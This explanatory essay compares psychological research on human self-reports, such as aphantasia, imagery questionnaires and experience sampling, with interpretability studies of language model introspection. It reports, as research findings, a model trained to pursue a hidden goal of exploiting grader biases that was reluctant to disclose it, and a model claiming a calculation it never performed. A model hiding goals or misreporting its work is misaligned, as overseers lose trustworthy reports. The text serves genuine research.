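# Human introspection as a baseline for judging what language models know about themselves

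## What it means for a self-report to be right

A self-report is a statement that a person or a language model makes about its own states or processes, such as "I have a headache" or "I carried the 1". Psychologists have studied people's self-reports for more than a century and found many unreliable. Language models now produce fluent self-reports on request, and researchers have begun to check them, partly with methods from the research on people.

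Some people say they cannot form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment in which Liu and Bartolomeo asked such people to imagine pairs of things, such as a beaver and a fox, and judge which was longer. They were as accurate as people with ordinary imagery, but slower on everything except spatial layouts.

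Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it instead describes the school method of carrying the 1.

The aphantasia and Claude cases are both report–ability gaps, mismatches between what a subject says about its processing and what its performance suggests. A gap does not show whether the report or the inference from performance is wrong. People with aphantasia may have no mental images and solve the task some other way, or they may form images that never reach awareness. The evidence against Claude's account is stronger because researchers examined the model's internal computation, although Anthropic concedes that its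 method captures only a fraction of it. These cases raise the questions of how anyone can test a model's self-reports, and whether a false one counts against the model's honesty or shows only that the model had no access to what it was describing.

### How a model answers, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them, drawing on the tokens that came before. At the top the network gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the pick is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

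$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low $T$ the top-scoring token nearly always wins, and at a high $T$ unlikely tokens get a real chance.

Claude's sentence about carrying the 1 comes out of this same loop. The network can build it from the text so far, from numbers it has already computed, and from what it learned in training. Training does little to favour the numbers. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes the usual stages, in which the model learns first to predict text that others wrote, then to give answers that users like, then to give answers that pass a check, such as working code. No stage directly rewards a true account of the model's own workings, and the training text is full of people's accounts of how they themselves think. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have described the sum as it did because it learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations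 that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers read them with probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear. The researcher collects the activations $a$ for many labelled texts, finds a direction $w$ that separates the labels, and checks whether the score $w \cdot a$ predicts the label on new texts. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that write code, the label is whether a program passes its tests, and $w$ is the difference between the average activations for passing and failing programs. *UniSteer* (2026) lists properties that earlier work has located in activations, including truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and task complexity.

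A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Roy and colleagues, whose work is cited in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found directions that detected signs of hallucination (confident invention), but intervening with those directions did not correct it. Information in the activations may also not reach what the model says about itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that a model can report only a limited set of its representations, which sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

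To find out what a pattern does, researchers change it. This is steering. The common recipe, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets out, starts from two contrasting sets of inputs, $X^+$ and $X^-$, and subtracts the average activations at one layer:

$$v = \bar{a}(X^+) - \bar{a}(X^-)$$

The researcher then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs, so that $a$ becomes $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Interventions can also show that a model relies on an intermediate step. Claude answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic replaced the internal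 concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

### Four properties of a report

People who call a self-report "right" may have any of four things in mind, and each can occur without the other three.

In the simplest sense, a self-report is right if it is *accurate*, meaning that what it states is true. Suppose a boy who wants a day off school says he has a fever. He believes he is perfectly well, but he does have one. His report is accurate but has no other merit. He would have said the same without the fever, a parent with a thermometer is better placed to know, and he thinks he is lying.

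A report is *grounded* if changing the reported state would change the report. Suppose a dieter reads the bathroom scales aloud to a friend who can also see the dial, and always subtracts five kilos. The dieter knows the number is false, but the report is grounded because it rises and falls with the dieter's weight. Models often give reports that are accurate but not grounded. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

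*Privileged access* is information about oneself that an outsider with the same inputs and the same behavioural record does not have. A dinner guest who dislikes the soup but calls it delicious has this access and doesn't use it. The compliment is false and insincere, and the guest would have said the same thing if the soup had been good. A liar can have privileged access because it depends on what the speaker is in a position to know, not on what they say. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite case. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The answer is accurate and depends on the person's actual temperature, but the experimenter already knew everything in it.

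An outsider who can question a model thousands of times can work out tendencies that a reader of one conversation would miss, so a claim that the model has privileged access to itself means little unless it is clear what the outsider has access to.

*Sincerity* is saying what one believes. A man who snores may sincerely tell his wife that he doesn't, but he would say so whether or not he snored, and she has the evidence that he does. When a sincere speaker fills a gap in his self-knowledge with a plausible story, psychologists call the result confabulation.

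Sincerity is the hardest of the four to apply to a model, because it requires some idea of what the model takes to be true, apart from what it says. Two cases from Anthropic show how much the internal evidence can differ when a report is false or missing. In one, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but researchers found no trace of a calculation. They compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, giving an answer without regard to whether it is true. In the other, researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automatic graders used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, although its activations contained features that represented those biases. Claude's explanation of how it did the sum doesn't closely resemble either case, since nothing suggests that it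 had access to a correct account of the addition that it could have withheld.

### Competing definitions of introspection

Introspection is, roughly, learning about one's own current or recent states in a way that outsiders cannot. It is hard to define precisely, even in people (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). On one traditional view, the mind is directly aware of itself. On a rival view, people work out their own minds much as they work out other people's, by applying a theory of how minds behave. Researchers on language models have inherited this disagreement. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gave an early definition for models, describing introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data. One of its conditions is that a stronger model with the same training data, asked the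 same question, would not report the fact. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this condition because many models would give that answer. Four proposals have shaped most of the argument since.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, side with the rival view and propose the least demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links that state to the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. Asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it cannot do. The claim most likely came from imitating human writers, so it does not meet the definition. In the other example, Gemini was asked to estimate whether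 its temperature setting was high or low. At a low setting, it judged from its own consistent and unadventurous responses that the temperature was relatively low. The user chooses the temperature for each conversation, so the answer cannot come from training alone. Because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the estimate, Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

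Song and colleagues do not count it as introspection when a model guesses its sampling temperature from its own text, because anyone who read the text could make the same guess. They define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power and full access to the network could in principle recover almost anything in it. Under this definition, a model still introspects if it easily gets information that an outsider could get only with a computationally intensive probe. The model need not be infallible. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may need narrowing, since it would include a shortcut for reading the value of one artificial neuron, which few people would call introspection.

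Lindsey gives more weight to the route inside the model than to the comparison with an outsider, and sets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, in the sense already given. It must be internal, meaning that the state does not influence the report through text the model has already produced. This excludes the temperature estimate, and also a model that rereads its own strange answers and notices from them that someone has tricked it past its safeguards. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally registers the state as a state.

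Lindsey explains this last criterion with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the push supplies "love". The sentence is true, and it depends on the state by an internal route, but the model did not register anything about itself before the last word. A better question is whether it notices any unexpected thought, since the push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey used questions of that kind to test whether models notice a planted concept, and says that the experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

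Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, put the most weight on second-order representation, in which one internal state represents another and is not merely affected by it. They treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection, because the report must also come from a second-order representation. They observe that everything a model does draws on its activations, yet nobody thinks a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes a threshold. This rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything. Similarly, a bimetallic strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and calling the strip a representation of temperature explains little beyond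 what the bending already explains.

The same demand means that a mechanism Binder and colleagues suggested for their own results would not count as introspection. A model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number could silently compute the answer and then check whether it is even. An outsider might be unable to do that, so the model's access is privileged, but the model has only answered the question early and looked at the result. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They also grant that the researchers they criticise define what they study by its function. They object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites.

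These disagreements about what to count affect how to read the results. In *LLM Introspection*, a review of a year of experiments with planted concepts, Shiller (2026) calls the current findings "fairly messy". Which definition a test should use depends partly on the test's purpose, and making that argument requires presenting the evidence first.

### What a human baseline could be

"The human baseline" can mean at least three things. Which one is meant may affect whether it is unfair to hold models to a standard that people also fail, if they misreport their own minds.

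Human introspection can serve as a baseline of average accuracy, which means comparing how often people's reports about themselves are true on some task with how often a model's are. This comparison is the easiest to state, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers can work these out for some things, such as how heavily a person weighs price against size when choosing a flat, by inferring the weights from many choices. Nobody has correct answers for how vivid a person's mental image is.

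A human baseline can also mean the spread between people. The standard imagery questionnaire, the VVIQ, adds up 16 self-ratings into a score from 16 to 80. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, the aphantasic participants averaged about 18, with 70% of them at the minimum score, and a comparison group averaged about 58. These ratings don't measure accuracy, so they can't show who is right about their own images. They do suggest that a single average may describe few actual people, and that a model whose reports differ from the human average could still fall well inside the human range.

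The human baseline can also mean the kinds of error people make. Singh and colleagues use this sense when they cite research in which people invented explanations for their own behaviour, or relied on shallow cues such as familiarity to judge how well they had memorised something. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes work in which Jacobs and colleagues tested a person with aphantasia, who did as well as others on a working-memory task but had little insight into their own performance. Researchers can use errors like these to decide which controls to build into a test of a model.

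Human baselines are less useful for interpreting a particular false report. A model could match people's average accuracy and still make mistakes that no person would make, like Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud. It can also give a false report by saying what a person would say. A schoolchild who adds 36 and 59 on paper and reports carrying the 1 is usually right, but Claude gives the same explanation for a sum it did another way.

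## People who report no mental images and still pass imagery tests

### Galton's breakfast table and the modern questionnaire

In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture that morning's breakfast table and rate the "illumination, definition and coloring" of the image (Milton et al., 2021, *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*). Most of the scientists he questioned protested that mental images were unknown to them. According to Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, this astonished Galton because people who denied having images could still describe what they had seen in lifelike detail, and some of them painted at the level of Royal Academicians. Differences in visual memory were already common knowledge, as the philosopher Alexander Bain remarked at the time.

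Most researchers now use the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents picture four scenes: a relative or friend, a sunrise, a familiar shop and a landscape. They rate how vividly they see four details of each scene. For the sunrise, these are the sun coming up, the sky clearing, a flash of lightning and a rainbow. Ratings run from 1, for no image and only the knowledge that one is thinking of the thing, to 5, for an image as clear and vivid as normal vision.

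Researchers disagree about how low a total score must be to count as aphantasia. Phillips traces one common cutoff, 32, to the score of a single self-described aphantasic. Other teams use 30, 25 or 23, and some accept only the minimum of 16. The choice matters because people who score 32 can report very different imagery. Someone who rates all 16 images "vague and dim" scores 32, and so does someone who reports eight moderately clear images and eight blanks.

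Estimates of how many people have aphantasia depend on the cut-off. Phillips gives a range of 1–4%. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, put it at 3–5%, but cite a survey in which only 0.7% reported no visual imagery at all. All of these figures are far below the majority Galton found among scientists. The scientists in his circle may have been very unusual, or they may have understood the question differently from later respondents.

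The VVIQ has high reliability, meaning that people who retake it tend to get similar scores, but this doesn't make scores comparable between people. Nobody can directly compare their own images with someone else's, so two people with the same experience might in good faith rate it 2 and 4. Monzel and colleagues think that people can't reliably judge how good their imagery is compared with other people's, unless they have no imagery. If so, a report of having no images deserves more trust than the difference between scores of 50 and 60.

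### How people with aphantasia perform

Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, compared 20 people who had never had visual images with 20 people of similar age and estimated IQ who had them. The first group averaged about 17 on the VVIQ and the second about 64. Psychologists have long used mental imagery to explain how people do three of the tasks, and participants had to do those three without moving their hands or heads.

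In the spatial span task, boxes on a screen change colour one after another and the participant taps them in the same order. People often say they remember the order by joining the boxes with imaginary lines. Both groups had a median span of seven boxes and made about the same number of errors.

In the Stockings of Cambridge task, participants see two arrangements of three coloured balls and work out in their heads the fewest moves, up to six, needed to turn one into the other. The groups were equally accurate. The aphantasic group seemed to slow down more on problems with five or six moves, but the difference at each level fell just short of significance after Pounder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

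In mental rotation, participants see two figures built from cubes and judge whether one is a turned version of the other. Both groups took longer when the angle between the figures was larger, as expected if people turn the shape in their minds at a limited speed. The groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy or speed. When Pounder and colleagues reanalysed the data with only the 17 aphantasic people who had scored 16, that subgroup was slower. They advise caution about this result because they ran many extra tests to look at the subgroup and had not registered their analysis in advance.

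These tasks give people plenty of time to find a strategy that doesn't need a mental image. A person who sees a tilted line for a full second can think "two o'clock" and remember the words. Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022), in *Memory without Imagery*, tried to prevent this. They showed a patch of light and dark stripes for 250 milliseconds, then one second of random visual noise to erase any lingering trace. Nine seconds after the noise, participants turned a wheel to match the tilt they remembered. On half the trials, they spent the wait on a second task, remembering where dots had appeared in a grid.

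Knight and colleagues expected the aphantasic group to do worse, especially after the interruption, but found no significant difference. The average error across both groups was about 13 degrees on uninterrupted trials and 19 degrees on interrupted ones. All 20 aphantasic participants had scored 16 on the VVIQ. Knight and colleagues dropped five of the 22 people in the comparison group, leaving 17, because those five seemed to be answering at random. This can't have hidden a deficit in the aphantasic group, since it made the comparison group more accurate.

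How strong is a result of "no difference"? Both teams calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{difference})}$$

The Bayes factor was 2.60 for spatial span in Pounder's experiment and 2.53 for the comparison between groups in Knight's. Values between 1 and 3 are usually considered weak evidence. These experiments make a large deficit unlikely, but with about 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small one.

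Later studies disagree. Knight, Milton and Zeman (2026), in *Aphantasia and visual working memory*, again found no direct evidence of impairment in behaviour or in how accurately a classifier could read brain activity. But according to Aphantasia Network's *Research library*, Zhao, Vogel and Bainbridge found that aphantasic participants were less accurate on average at briefly remembering colours, fractals and words. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) partly reconciles these results, because the deficits it lists in short-term visual memory come mainly from demanding tasks that require remembering fine distinctions.

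Larger differences appear when people have to produce a memory in their own way. Bainbridge and colleagues asked participants to study a photograph of a scene and draw it from memory. In an interview in Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*, Bainbridge says the aphantasic group drew fewer objects, with less detail and colour, and wrote more labels. But they put the objects in the right places as often as the others and were as good at recognising the photographs afterwards. When they copied a photograph in front of them, their drawings were no sparser than other people's.

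Phillips doubts that the sparse drawings show a poorer memory. The aphantasic participants were also much less likely to draw things that had not been in the photograph, as one would expect if they were more cautious. If two people remember a kitchen equally well, but one draws only the objects they are certain of and the other also draws those that seem likely, the first will leave out more real objects and invent fewer. The same objection applies to eyewitness memory, where Dando and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia gave less complete accounts that were no less accurate.

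Aphantasic people may have drawn fewer invented objects because they were cautious, but their lack of images could also explain it, since vivid imagery might lead people to add things to a remembered kitchen that were never there. Their equally good recognition doesn't settle how much they remember, because seeing the photograph again may bring back information that a person can't turn into a picture unaided. The drawings don't settle it either.

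### Physiological evidence for the denials

Some bodily and perceptual reactions depend on what a person imagines and are hard to fake. If people with aphantasia have ordinary images and merely describe them differently, they should show these reactions like anyone else.

One test uses binocular rivalry. Each eye looks at a different pattern, say green horizontal stripes for the left eye and red vertical stripes for the right. People see one pattern for a while, then the other, rather than a blend. Someone who has just imagined the green stripes is more likely to see green first. Keogh and Pearson, whose work Phillips reviews, found no such effect in people with aphantasia.

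Pupil size offers another test, because the pupil narrows when a person imagines something bright as well as when they see it. Kay and colleagues found this response to imagined brightness in people with typical imagery but not in people with aphantasia. To check whether the aphantasic participants were trying, they also varied the number of items to imagine. These participants' pupils changed size with that number, which is a sign of effort.

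Wicken and colleagues measured sweating, which increases with fear. People with typical imagery sweated more as they read frightening stories. People with aphantasia showed almost no change, though they did respond to frightening pictures, so they were not simply harder to scare.

None of these measurements requires anyone to rate an experience, so differences in how people use a rating scale can't explain the results. However, Monzel and colleagues note that the rivalry effect correlates with reported vividness only if the sample includes people who have no images. The test can therefore support a person's report of having no images, but it can't show that someone who scores 75 really has more vivid images than someone who scores 55.

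### What brain scanners can still detect

If something like an image remains in aphantasia, it might show up in the visual cortex. Chang and colleagues scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*. The aphantasic participants had scored near the bottom of the VVIQ and shown the expected result in the rivalry test. Everyone looked at striped patterns and later tried to imagine them.

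A classifier could identify which pattern an aphantasic person was trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Mind blindness decoded* (Matson, 2025) describes this activity as a "blueprint" for an image that the person can't consciously see. In people with typical imagery, activity during imagining resembled activity during seeing closely enough that a classifier trained on one also worked on the other. This wasn't true of people with aphantasia. Their activity also spread across both sides of the brain, while other people's was mainly on one.

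Like a probe on a language model, the classifier doesn't show whether the person uses the information, or what form it takes. Finding the information in the visual cortex is only limited evidence that it is visual. Phillips cites an experiment in which Vetter and colleagues could tell what kind of sound a blindfolded person was hearing from activity in the early visual cortex.

Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, argue that activity so unlike perception should not count as unconscious imagery. Elsewhere, Scholz and colleagues set four conditions for unconscious imagery, which Monzel and colleagues summarise. The activity should occur in the right sensory system, differ from one imagined thing to another, resemble the activity in perception and have the same effects as conscious imagery. Chang's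 result meets the first two conditions and fails the third, and the rivalry and pupil experiments count against the fourth. A defender of unconscious imagery could reply that these conditions are too strict. According to the blog post *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, such a defender would have to concede that unconscious imagery differs from conscious imagery in its content, its format or both.

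Other brain scans have given mixed results. Cabbai and colleagues played sounds such as barking to people with and without aphantasia. Scientific American reports that activity in the visual cortex carried information about what made the sound in both groups, although the aphantasic people said they saw nothing. When the researchers asked the aphantasic people to visualise the dog deliberately, a classifier could not detect it from that activity. This conflicts with Chang's finding that deliberate attempts to visualise stripes left a readable trace, though dogs and stripes are different enough that both findings could be right. Liu and colleagues found that aphantasic people had weaker connections between a visual area called the fusiform imagery node and the frontal regions that are active when people imagine things. Wu and Yu (2026), in *Feedback to early visual cortex is required for conscious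 visual experience*, attribute the difference to the signals that travel back to the visual cortex.

Together, the scans make it likely that people with aphantasia represent something specific in visual areas at least some of the time, but they are weaker evidence that what they represent is an image.

### Five explanations of the gap

Phillips reviews four explanations of how people can deny having mental images and still do well on imagery tests. They may use words differently from their listeners, be wrong about their own experience, use imagery without being aware of it, or do the task by some other means. Phillips defends a fifth explanation, that the question they were asked was too narrow to cover the ability they use. Each kind of explanation could also account for a gap between report and ability on any other subject.

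#### A different use of words

One explanation is that people with aphantasia have much the same images as everyone else and only describe them differently. Of two people with equally faint images, one might call them vague and dim, while the other says there is no image because the experience is nothing like seeing. The wording of the VVIQ allows for this, and some answers do change with the question. In a survey by Zeman and colleagues that Phillips cites, 30% of the people who scored 16 said they had occasional "brief flashes" of imagery. But the flashes might be involuntary, in which case both answers could be true.

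Phillips objects that many people with aphantasia can compare their lack of visual imagery with the imagery they have in other senses. Phillips, who has aphantasia, reports a clear "mind's ear" but nothing like it for vision. Someone who uses the word "image" in the ordinary way for sounds is unlikely to use it in an odd way only for sights. How widely this argument applies depends on how many people are in that position, and estimates vary. Phillips cites a survey in which about 30% of people with aphantasia lacked only visual imagery, while Monzel and colleagues give 10%. The physiological results are a greater problem for the vocabulary explanation, because using a word differently wouldn't stop a pupil from narrowing. If that explanation were right in some cases, the listener would have misunderstood the denial, but the speaker would not be mistaken about their own mind.

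#### Faulty introspection

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are often wrong about their own conscious experience. Applied to aphantasia, this view means that people with the condition have conscious images but fail to notice them. The evidence for this is mostly that people's ratings of their imagery predict performance poorly, both among people who have images and among people who don't. If people with high ratings do no better at mental rotation than people with low ones, perhaps neither group knows much about its images.

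But it would be odd for introspection to fail so selectively, since the same people have no difficulty reporting what they see and feel, and often what they hear in their minds. One patient's history also counts against faulty introspection. Scientific American describes a man who told the neurologist Adam Zeman that his mind's eye had vanished after a heart procedure. His brain responded normally when he looked at famous faces, but differently from other people's when he tried to imagine them. His report changed when his brain's behaviour apparently did, as we would expect of a grounded report. A single patient can't show that people who have never had images are equally reliable. Of the five explanations, though, only faulty introspection makes the denial of imagery a plain mistake about conscious experience, though a sincere one.

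#### Unconscious imagery and blindsight

In 1970 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished imagery as an experience from imagery as a process. Michel, Morales and colleagues, in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, argue that people with aphantasia have the process without the experience. They point to mental rotation tasks, where people with aphantasia take longer at larger angles, just as others do. It is hard to see why a verbal description would produce that pattern. They also cite a brain-scanning experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which a classifier could read a remembered tilt from the visual cortex equally well in people with weak and strong imagery. In both groups, the classifier's accuracy predicted how well people remembered the tilt.

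Michel and colleagues use blindsight as a model for how this could work. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see anything in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when an experimenter makes them choose between two answers about what is there. Michel and colleagues suggest that aphantasia is the same thing for mental imagery, and they call using information without experiencing it "blank access". They don't claim that the hidden imagery is fully normal, since some aphantasic people are slower at rotation. They also use the comparison to explain the sparse drawings and memories, since people who aren't aware of having information will volunteer less of it, even when a forced choice would bring it out.

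Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, reject the comparison between aphantasia and blindsight. People with blindsight usually do only slightly better than chance, and feel that they are guessing. People with aphantasia often do as well as anyone else, and say that they "just know" that spinach is darker than lettuce. So they have conscious access to the answer, if not to a picture. Phillips suggests instead that blindsight itself may be misdescribed. On one interpretation, people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision and are too cautious to call it seeing. If so, the analogy would support faint conscious imagery in aphantasia just as well as unconscious imagery.

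The missing physiological effects are also a problem for this explanation. If unconscious images are good enough to support memory and mental rotation, they should also affect binocular rivalry, pupil size and sweating. Michel and colleagues reply that people who believe they can't form images may not have tried, particularly when the task didn't penalise them for not trying. Phillips finds this implausible. Wicken and colleagues checked that participants had understood the frightening stories, and images of a story normally arise without effort. In the pupil experiment, the aphantasic participants were evidently working at the task. Michel and colleagues could still be right, because effort at a task doesn't prove that someone is forming an image, but they have to explain several separate results.

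Michel and colleagues also propose a better test, which would compare how well people report whether something was present with how well they do when made to choose between two options, and look for the mismatch found in blindsight. If unconscious imagery exists, "I have no images" would be true of a person's experience but false of what their brain was doing. Most people who say it are presumably describing their experience.

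#### Alternative strategies

People with aphantasia may have no images of any kind and get the answers another way. There is good evidence that some do. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones. In a memory experiment that Phillips describes, Keogh and colleagues found this pattern in people with typical imagery but not in people with aphantasia, who also said they relied less on picturing the lines. Zeman's heart patient had trouble with a spatial memory task while he repeated the word "the" aloud, but not while he tapped out a pattern. Most people show the reverse, so he was probably using words.

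Phillips doubts that such strategies can explain everything, and relies on Knight's experiment, which aimed to rule them out. But Knight and colleagues think the most likely explanation of their result is that participants still used a non-visual method, such as thinking of the tilt as a clock time or an angle. Because the experiment ran online, they couldn't make participants repeat a word to keep them from naming the tilt. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against these strategies than its design suggests.

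Zhao and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the same heart patient's brain while he judged rotated letters, and found the signal that normally accompanies mental rotation. This result is harder to explain if he used a purely verbal method. When the letters were mirror-reversed, the signal disappeared although he was still highly accurate. Zhao and colleagues concluded that he had switched methods, so even one person may use more than one strategy.

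If alternative strategies fully explain how people who report no mental images pass imagery tests, their reports are true, and any researcher who assumed the tests required images was wrong.

#### Spared spatial imagery

Phillips favours an explanation that Blazhenkova and Pechenkova proposed in 2019, that most people with aphantasia lack visual-object imagery but have spatial imagery. Visual-object imagery presents colour, brightness, texture and the look of a thing from one viewpoint. Spatial imagery presents layout, direction and shape more schematically, and need not belong to any one sense. A person can imagine where the kitchen door is, or how a key would turn in the hand, without picturing the door or the key.

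Phillips describes one patient with brain damage who had excellent spatial imagery but did badly with colours, faces and animals, and another with the opposite problem. The tasks that aphantasic people pass are mostly spatial, such as joining boxes with lines, turning a shape and remembering a tilt, and these don't need colour or texture. The effects that aphantasic people fail to show come from brightness, colour or a vivid scene.

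The VVIQ has no items that would detect a bare sense of layout. Its items include a rising sun and a rainbow, and people rate each image against normal vision. Someone whose only imagery is a sense of layout would naturally choose "no image at all". People with aphantasia score at least as high as others on a different questionnaire with items about rotating figures and picturing schematic diagrams. Answers to such items also predict performance in a way that VVIQ answers don't. When Dean and Morris asked people how easily they could imagine the particular shape in front of them turning, several of the ratings correlated with their performance at mental rotation. This suggests that some of the poor match between reports and performance came from asking the wrong question.

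The account has weak points. The rivalry patterns in the example above differ in direction as well as colour. If people with aphantasia can imagine a tilt, one might expect this to give the matching pattern some advantage. Phillips attributes the missing effect to a lack of colour imagery, so he has to assume that a schematic tilt is too unlike seeing to affect rivalry. Spatial imagery also cannot explain how people with aphantasia compared the colours of fruit and vegetables in Liu and Bartolomeo's experiment. Phillips thinks they used general knowledge, so he still relies on an alternative strategy to explain part of the evidence.

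The line between spared imagery and an alternative strategy is also hard to draw exactly. Reeder, Pounder and colleagues found that aphantasic people remembered the direction of stripes as well as others did, and that they strongly preferred spatial and bodily methods to verbal ones. Some imagined tracing the line with a finger. Phillips counts that as imagery because he includes movement and touch, whereas someone who used "imagery" only for pictures would call it an alternative strategy. Both would agree that a person who did this and reported no visual images was telling the truth.

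### What follows from normal performance

Each explanation may be right for some people, since aphantasia is defined by a score rather than a known cause. The physiological evidence makes it unlikely that either word use or faulty introspection accounts for most cases. The other three explanations differ on how people do memory or rotation tasks, but under all of them, people could be right when they say they have no conscious visual images.

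Normal performance on an imagery test does not by itself show that a person's denial of imagery is false, because people can rotate a shape mentally without picturing it. Phillips and Pounder both cite experiments in which people blind from birth do mental rotation, presumably through touch and movement. Similarly, if a language model solved a puzzle written to require images, that would not settle whether it had pictured anything. Better evidence comes from effects that depend on the image itself, not just on getting the answer right. In aphantasia, the rivalry, pupil and skin tests have mostly supported the people who say they see nothing.

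## People's general claims about their inner speech against sampled moments

People filling in the VVIQ form an image before they rate it, but people describing their inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads, tend to make broader claims, such as "I always think in words". Such a claim covers years of thinking, most of which the speaker paid no attention to at the time. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a way to check these claims by collecting people's reports of single moments and counting how many include inner speech.

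### How researchers sample a moment

Hurlburt calls the method Descriptive Experience Sampling, or DES. A participant goes about an ordinary day with a device that beeps in one ear at random, about six times in three hours. At each beep, they jot down what they were experiencing just before it. According to the 2015 review *Inner Speech*, only the last second or two before the beep counts, and researchers discourage remarks about what the participant "always" does.

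An interviewer goes through the notes with the participant within a day. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, the interviewer always begins by asking what, "if anything", was in the participant's experience at the moment of the beep. The interviewer does not ask whether the participant was talking to themselves or seeing a picture. *Inner experience in the scanner* explains that inner speech comes up only if the participant describes something like it, in whatever words. The interviewer then tries to establish whether it was really happening at the beep.

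The participant then collects more samples, and the cycle repeats over four to ten days. The repetition trains the participant, since Hurlburt thinks people often can't describe a moment of their experience well without practice. He usually discards the first day's samples as unreliable.

### How often each kind of experience occurs

In 2008 Heavey and Hurlburt used DES to sample ten moments from each of 30 students. Five kinds of experience each turned up in roughly a quarter of the moments: inner speech, mental images, feelings, sensory awareness and unsymbolised thinking. Sensory awareness means attending to a sensation for its own sake, such as the exact grey of a piece of plastic. Unsymbolised thinking means having a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols, as when someone wonders whether they locked the door without inwardly saying or picturing anything. In *The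 Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* (2018), Gregory leaves open whether unsymbolised thinking is real.

Two later studies offer a comparison with these figures. In *What goes on in the resting-state* (2015), Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues trained five Berlin residents in DES and sampled moments from their everyday lives. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (2019), Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues instead asked 260 students for a general estimate. The students marked lines running from "never" to "always" and from "none" to "all", and the researchers read the marks as percentages.

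| Kind of experience | Sampled moments, 30 students | Lowest and highest of five people in Berlin | Average estimate, 260 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | 26% | 8–39% | 68% |
| Mental images | 34% | 0–85% | 66% |
| Unsymbolised thinking | 22% | 0–25% | 38% |
| Feelings | 26% | 13–72% | 74% |
| Sensory awareness | 22% | 6–94% | 62% |

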